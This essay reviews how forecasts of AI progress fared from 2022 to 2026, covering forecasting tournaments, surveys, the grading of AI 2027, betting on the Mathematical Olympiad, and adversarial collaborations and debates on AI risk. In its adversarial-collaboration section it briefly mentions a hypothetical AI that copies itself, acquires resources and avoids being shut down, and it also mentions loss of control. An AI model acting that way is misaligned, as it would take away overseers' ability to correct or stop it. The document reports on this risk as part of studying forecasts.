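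Across all the resolved questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and this made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

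Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining forecasts helped a lot, but even the median forecast across the whole tournament didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, the result supports starting from a trend, and anyone who departs from one should be able to explain why.

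LEAP's members began forecasting in 2025, after the tournament's benchmark surprises, and still underestimated the pace of progress. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports an actual score of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert expected 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but Todd puts the best score of 2025 at 53%.

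The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon show how this can happen. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

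Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings, which over the rest of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months, the long-run rate in METR's original paper. But by then horizons had been growing considerably faster for about two years, so the median expert was forecasting as if that faster growth would end at once. Todd admits to a milder version of the same mistake, often picking a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

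The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) by Good Judgment, the company that organises many superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the result as of July 2026. The results fit a tie better than a win for AI, so the forecasts are still unresolved.

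### People who follow AI closely

Forecasters with short timelines did much better on benchmarks. A newsletter and website about AI, the AI Digest, ran a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 and got 421 usable responses, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. This table shows part of the survey:

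| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
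| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other when the responses were combined. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

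Of these forecasts, the one for revenue counts most against the view that AI is overhyped. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But even the tripling that the more bullish respondents described would have raised that to only $19 billion.

Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure of. On average across seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the truth, close to the ideal 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median answers had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions, all decided by one company, are weak evidence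 of how well the respondents forecast.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* grades its own scenario by checking whether and when reality reached each number in it. It expresses the result as a *pace*, where 1 means exactly on schedule. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it by October. A rise forecast to take two months took about six, so on a simple reckoning the pace was about a third. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

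In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. That figure depends on how they averaged their 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Averaging by category, so that computing power counted only once, gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because they are more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve than about how much there will be.

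That is a sensible reason, but the choice moves the date by about a year. The scenario ends with superintelligence in late 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 49 months, until mid-2029, and at 84% it would take 38 months, until mid-2028. Both dates assume that progress keeps the same pace relative to the scenario throughout, including the part where AI speeds up AI research, which is the most disputed.

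By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. The two grades are not quite comparable, because the group dropped some older predictions from the second one. These included benchmark scores for mid-2025, such as SWE-bench Verified, where the best model had gained 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The group also dropped some predictions about computing power, so it isn't obvious whether the new list raised or lowered the grade overall.

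AI 2027's authors are grading their own forecasts, and they have admitted errors in both directions. One was a graph of time horizons that titotal found to be faulty. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the actual model.

Naam, an outsider, graded the scenario much more harshly. He compared its 80% time horizons with the length of tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google, and found the scenario's figures 111 and 114 times too high. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, which would take more than two years at four months per doubling. But the scenario was less than two years old, so slow progress can hardly explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and office work, which already existed when the authors started. Naam's result is a good reason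 to doubt that the scenario describes real work correctly, but it doesn't measure the pace of progress.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. Five of its 11 predictions had been settled by 4 September, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. In the other four, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

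Todd looked at roughly the same period and found that nearly everybody had predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main exception, and they had predicted progress only slightly too fast. Todd judged that a reader who took "six months" from a company leader to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd measures how late it was. Todd also relies mostly on benchmarks and revenue, whereas several of the ledger's predictions concern jobs. Even the same event can be scored in opposite ways. The ledger scores Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own prediction that AI would function "more like employees" in 2025 to be fairly accurate.

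Todd also belongs to the field being scored. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and later joined LEAP as a forecaster. A finding that the bullish forecasters were right, and if anything too cautious, makes that article look better. But Todd also reports some embarrassing misses, including the 7% forecast for a Millennium problem, and LEAP recorded many of the forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

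Some less prominent forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. For example, ryan_greenblatt thought an eight-hour time horizon was plausible for August 2025. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

### How the choice of forecasts changes the verdict

A grader who looks only at events that have happened will conclude that forecasters gave dates that were too late, even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. Suppose researchers forecast 100 milestones, each with a median date 30 years away and the same chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. After 21 months, about four should have happened. Those four forecasts will look more than 28 years too late, while it is too early for any of the other 96 to look wrong.

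Citing only the Millennium problem from the 2024 survey carries this risk. Counting every milestone, including those that haven't happened, avoids it. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed all 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and found that researchers' predictions had been "just right" on the whole, though deciding when AI had reached a milestone was partly subjective. So the researchers' record before 2023 doesn't show the one-sided error seen in their forecasts about mathematics.

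A list of bold predictions with deadlines has the opposite bias. A prediction that something will happen "by 2025" can be scored in 2026, while "not before 2060" can't be scored for decades unless the event comes early. Public figures also get more attention for predicting that something is imminent. Many of their statements can't be scored at all. *2025 in AI predictions*, a catalogue of such remarks, includes a statement by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. The journalist Kevin Roose's prediction that a company will soon claim to have created AGI is easier to resolve, but such a claim wouldn't show that AGI exists.

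Questions about a quantity on a fixed date, such as the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, avoid both biases, because the answer can turn out higher or lower than the forecast. The tournament, LEAP and the AI Digest survey all used many questions of this kind, so their results deserve more weight than any list compiled afterwards. Such questions still over-represent tasks that a computer can score, which are the most convenient to ask about and also the ones AI companies train hardest for.

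The date of the grading also affects the verdict. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grading in February 2026 and said their timelines had lengthened during 2025. Todd wrote in October, after months of faster progress and the breakthroughs in mathematics. A grader writing in a slow year would have judged the sceptics more favourably.

### Capabilities and the economy

Even allowing for these caveats, most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do between 2022 and 2026. Several groups answering different questions made large errors, and the largest were in mathematics and programming. However, people who followed AI closely made roughly accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025.

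Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the economy held up. Todd writes that most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and that none has appeared. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues described AI's effect on overall employment as small, though they cited some evidence that companies were hiring fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI. They also cited an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that roughly half of US growth in early 2025 came from the AI boom. That growth came largely from companies buying equipment and software, so it doesn't show that AI was making workers more productive.

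This success is only weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because people with short timelines made the same prediction. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. If one side gives an outcome a 95% chance and the other gives it 90%, seeing that outcome favours the first side by less than 1.1 to 1. Economic data will help show which side is right only once their forecasts differ, which for many of them is near the end of the decade.

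Use of AI at work has grown somewhat faster than expected. Most of LEAP's forecasters thought AI would assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Revenue has also beaten most forecasts. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it had passed that by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Customers evidently find AI worth paying for, although its effects do not yet show up in national statistics.

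### From near-term accuracy to AGI

Earlier forecasting errors don't give a single factor for correcting the date for AGI. LEAP's experts expected AI to take about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took about one. They only modestly underestimated how fast AI use at work would grow. Their median for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. Dividing the remaining 24 years by five, to match the FrontierMath error, gives 2031, while a correction based on AI use at work would leave the date in the 2040s. Mathematics is also only part of AGI as LEAP defines it, which requires AI that is good at every office job.

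Picking the forecasters with the best recent records also doesn't settle disagreements about transformative AI. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference.

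Lifland has short timelines, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, they disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, rather than about how quickly the scores will rise. If both give the same forecast on a question, the outcome can't show which of them is right about AGI.

Forecasts with a good overall record can still be wrong on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

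There is even less evidence for judging takeoff forecasts, since no forecast of what happens after human-level AI has come due. The proofs of 2026 count against one argument for a slow takeoff, that AI can only recombine what people already know and so will contribute little to research. They are much less relevant to the other arguments, such as those based on shortages of chips for experiments or on diminishing returns, because a mathematical proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it.

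The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

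## Settling disputes about method

Questions that resolve in 2030 do little to help someone who has to decide in 2026 whose method to trust. Forecasters and sceptics have therefore tried to settle their differences more directly, through bets, structured collaborations, joint statements and debates. They have learned something from each, but none has brought the two sides to the same forecast.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

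In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a smoother takeoff than Yudkowsky did. They looked for an event they would predict differently and settled on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard" (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%.

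Those figures also imply how he should have reacted to a failure. A person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each result is. If *x* is his probability of a hard takeoff after four years without a gold medal, then

30% = 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × *x*,

which gives an *x* of about 28%. A failure would have moved him by less than two percentage points. By the same arithmetic, he thought a gold medal had only a 13% chance even if a hard takeoff was coming, and 6% if it wasn't.

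In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. The model solved five of the six problems but not the last and hardest. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes, and a prediction market on the same question paid out.

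Under the scoring Christiano had proposed, Yudkowsky gained one bit of credit, so an observer should double the odds that Yudkowsky's judgment is the better one. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained an eighth of a bit. One commenter thought even doubling the odds was far too much, because neither man had studied the question for long, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

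The bet settled little about takeoff, as Christiano had said in advance. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in the field. His loss was therefore only weak evidence against his view that progress is continuous in areas where many people are competing. When the result came in, a reader of the post admitted losing track of which underlying models of the world had produced the disagreement.

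Christiano's views have since changed much more than the bet required. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development.

### Building a bet that tests the dispute

A useful bet needs two probabilities that are far apart. The table compares the Olympiad bet with two invented ones. The last column gives the number of bits the first person would gain on average if their probability is correct.

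| Event | First person | Second person | If it happens | If it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for the first | 1.1 to 1 for the second | 0.05 bits |
| An event they disagree about strongly | 70% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 for the first | 2.3 to 1 for the second | 0.49 bits |
| An event they both expect | 95% | 90% | 1.06 to 1 for the first | 2 to 1 for the second | 0.02 bits |

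The 70–30 bet is worth about ten times as much as the Olympiad bet, because either result is informative.

The difference in probabilities must also come from the theories in dispute. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about a mathematics contest partly because they had different hunches about such contests. Scientists in other fields have the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which describes a test of rival theories of consciousness, warns that insisting on experiments for which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises, so that the experiment may end up testing something peripheral.

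A bet's wording can also weaken its link to the question in dispute. Solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for a gold medal, and some Olympiad problems can be solved by mechanical methods that need no general intelligence. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest estimated that a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points on the 2015 paper. Such a program would have won the bet for Yudkowsky but provided little evidence about AGI. OpenAI said that its model did not rely on narrow, task-specific methods, which makes the actual result more relevant, but the bet's terms did not require this.

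Timing was the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win only when it became clear that AI would transform or end the world before those four years were up, which Christiano called unsatisfying.

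Bettors can avoid the problem of payment by having the sceptic pay first. Suppose the sceptic pays $100 now, and the believer promises to repay $150 in 2045 if money is still useful then. A believer who gives that a 50% chance expects to repay $75, while a sceptic who gives it 95% expects to receive $142.50. Ignoring interest, both expect to gain, but the bet produces no evidence before 2045.

To get evidence earlier, the bettors need an event that would come before the disputed one. For takeoff, they could agree that the bet starts when a named assessor finds that AI completes 90% of a company's research tasks without help, and is void if the assessor never finds this. The bet would be on whether the next doubling of software efficiency, with the company's stock of chips held fixed, takes less time than the last one. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion should bet that it will.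 In a very fast takeoff, though, the result might arrive only months before it stopped being useful.

Terms also need to be exact. During their exchange, both men had mentioned the end of 2025, but the final definition required an AI built before the Olympiad in July. If an AI had first reached the standard in October, they could have argued about who had won. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page, records Christiano's attempt to clear up the confusion. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a clearer bet, with conditions borrowed from a Metaculus question and Zvi Mowshowitz as the agreed judge. Its author also asked how winning such bets could lead people to change their minds, which no contract can guarantee.

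### Eight weeks with the other side

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work out together which evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, were expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The project counted extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe.

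Participants talked on a private forum and held a one-to-one call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, meaning questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates for 2100. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in more depth.

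The estimates hardly converged:

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

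Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. In the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Other popular topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in capabilities, were less useful cruxes.

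Part of the reason is that the average of a person's possible future estimates must equal their current one, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The cruxes also come seventy years before the outcome. And participants gave estimates for one crux at a time, so the project couldn't measure how several surprises together would change their views.

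The two groups disagreed about the long run and about what counts as a good argument. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. This is close to the difference between academics and long-range forecasters, although most of these sceptics were themselves forecasters.

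A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because predicting a break with history takes more explanation than predicting more of the same. Another commenter replied that this was probably true but didn't help the concerned group, because an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. Both points have some force, but forecasting records are a weaker authority on AI than the second commenter assumes. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030.

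The table is also relevant to takeoff. The groups agreed almost exactly on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but their estimates of when it would replace humans as the main force in the world differed by 405 years. The institute says it still wants to explain why the sceptics expect such a long delay.

Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a complicated answer. Participants often learned under what conditions each theory holds, even if neither theory prevailed.

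### What rivals could sign together

*AI 2027* and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" both appeared in April 2025 and soon became the standard statements of opposite views. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two is hard to find. But in November 2025 they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk.

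According to a summary of Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, the *AI 2027* team accepted that AI could still be failing at routine real-world tasks in 2029, and that spreading useful AI through the economy is good. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, so safety can't depend on training alone. They also agreed that AI's economic impact would be comparable to the internet's, and that nobody should allow AI to improve itself without monitoring. Both sides supported independent audits, transparency from developers, more government expertise, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself.

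Agreeing to monitor self-improvement is a concession from people who doubt that it will lead to an explosion. But the signatories could support all of these policies without agreeing on a date or giving up their forecasts, which is probably why they were able to write the statement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* covers the main disagreements. It disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress.

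The agreement about 2029 also looks less stable now. A year after signing the statement, Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. If AI still fails at routine tasks in 2029, the statement will have proved more accurate than his forecast.

### Two probabilities in a debate

People have long debated takeoff without settling the question. Jane Street, a trading firm, hosted a live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) carried the firm's announcement of a new panel on the same question for October 2026, which listed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil among the panelists.

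Kokotajlo and Erdil also met on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They differed most on the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, traced the difference to the *software-only singularity*, an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips and data. Such an explosion might fit ten years of progress into six months, but Erdil thought the evidence for it was too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo replied that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

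These probabilities are best read as betting odds. Kokotajlo's group has a model, but neither man presented his figure as the output of a calculation, so checking code can't show which is right. If Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of an explosion is worth $50 to him and $20 to Erdil. If Erdil sold him the ticket for $35, each would expect to gain $15. Patel reports that both men thought the gap was not huge. An explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's estimate over Erdil's by 2.5 to 1, while the absence of one would favour Erdil's by only 1.6 to 1.

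Erdil and Kokotajlo would have to agree on the terms before betting. Patel's summary gives Erdil's estimate as around 20% before 2029, but in the conversation Erdil said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, which runs to late 2029. Kokotajlo also assumed that companies don't slow down substantially when he described his fears about losing control.

The debate located the disagreement and produced some predictions for 2027. Erdil expects that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who expects superintelligence that year should expect those things too, so seeing them wouldn't favour Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's. If AI still can't do them, Erdil and Kokotajlo will both have been too optimistic, Kokotajlo by far more.

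Erdil has also changed his position. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI was about three decades away, and his median for full automation is now 2040. The definitions may not match exactly, but events seem to have narrowed the disagreement between the two men more than their exchanges did.

### Changing one's mind in public

Patel changed sides two weeks before the debate. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

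He gave his evidence, so readers can check what persuaded him. Some of it came from inside the companies. METR had found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and Anthropic had reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The OpenAI figures measure spending, so they are weak evidence of how much faster the research went.

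AI's progress in mathematics affected Patel more. In 2024 AI could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need solutions much more than new theory.

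Patel kept one of his main reasons for long timelines. In his reply to critics, he still says that AI learns poorly on the job and is worse than people at almost everything. He notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. He no longer thinks this weakness will hold up AI research, where success is easier to check. A critic who wants to change his mind back can therefore focus on that claim.

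Patel also paid to test critics' argument that better training data depends on human knowledge that AI can't easily supply. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which took tens of thousands of dollars or more in computing. They found that data explained more of the progress than model design did, and that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without experts in other fields. Others can repeat the comparison with public datasets.

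A public change of mind isn't independent evidence, however. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write much of the essay, and the METR report Patel cites had already moved the AI Futures Project's own forecast. Anyone who updates on METR, then on the forecasters, then on Patel may be counting one observation three times. This is a real risk, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that whether peers changed their minds was among the most informative cruxes for both groups.

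### An order for settling disputes

Correcting errors first makes sense because the two sides can do it without agreeing about AI, as titotal and the *AI 2027* forecasters did. Otherwise, they can spend months arguing over a difference that comes from a mistake in the code, graphs or definitions.

The two sides can then agree on measurements before they know the results. Patel has proposed timing how long an AI takes to master a video game it has never seen, which is close to Erdil's prediction about Steam. To turn this into a shared test, the two sides would have to name the games, limit the hours of practice, and decide whether the developer may train its model on similar games. They would also have to agree on what to conclude about AI research from a good result.

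Next, each side should write down its probabilities for the events they disagree about, with a deadline and a judge. Both should also say how far each possible result would move them, as Christiano did. The average of someone's possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely they think each result is, should equal their current belief. So if they think success is likely and say it would move them a long way, a failure has to move them a long way in the other direction.

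The remaining disagreement is a difference in prior beliefs, and both sides should state it as a number. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% (odds of about 1 to 832) and the concerned group at 20% (1 to 4). Those odds differ by a factor of about 208. If each new piece of independent evidence doubled a sceptic's odds, about eight pieces would bring the median sceptic to the concerned group's estimate. An official who must decide before then can still ask whether a proposed policy is worth adopting at both probabilities.
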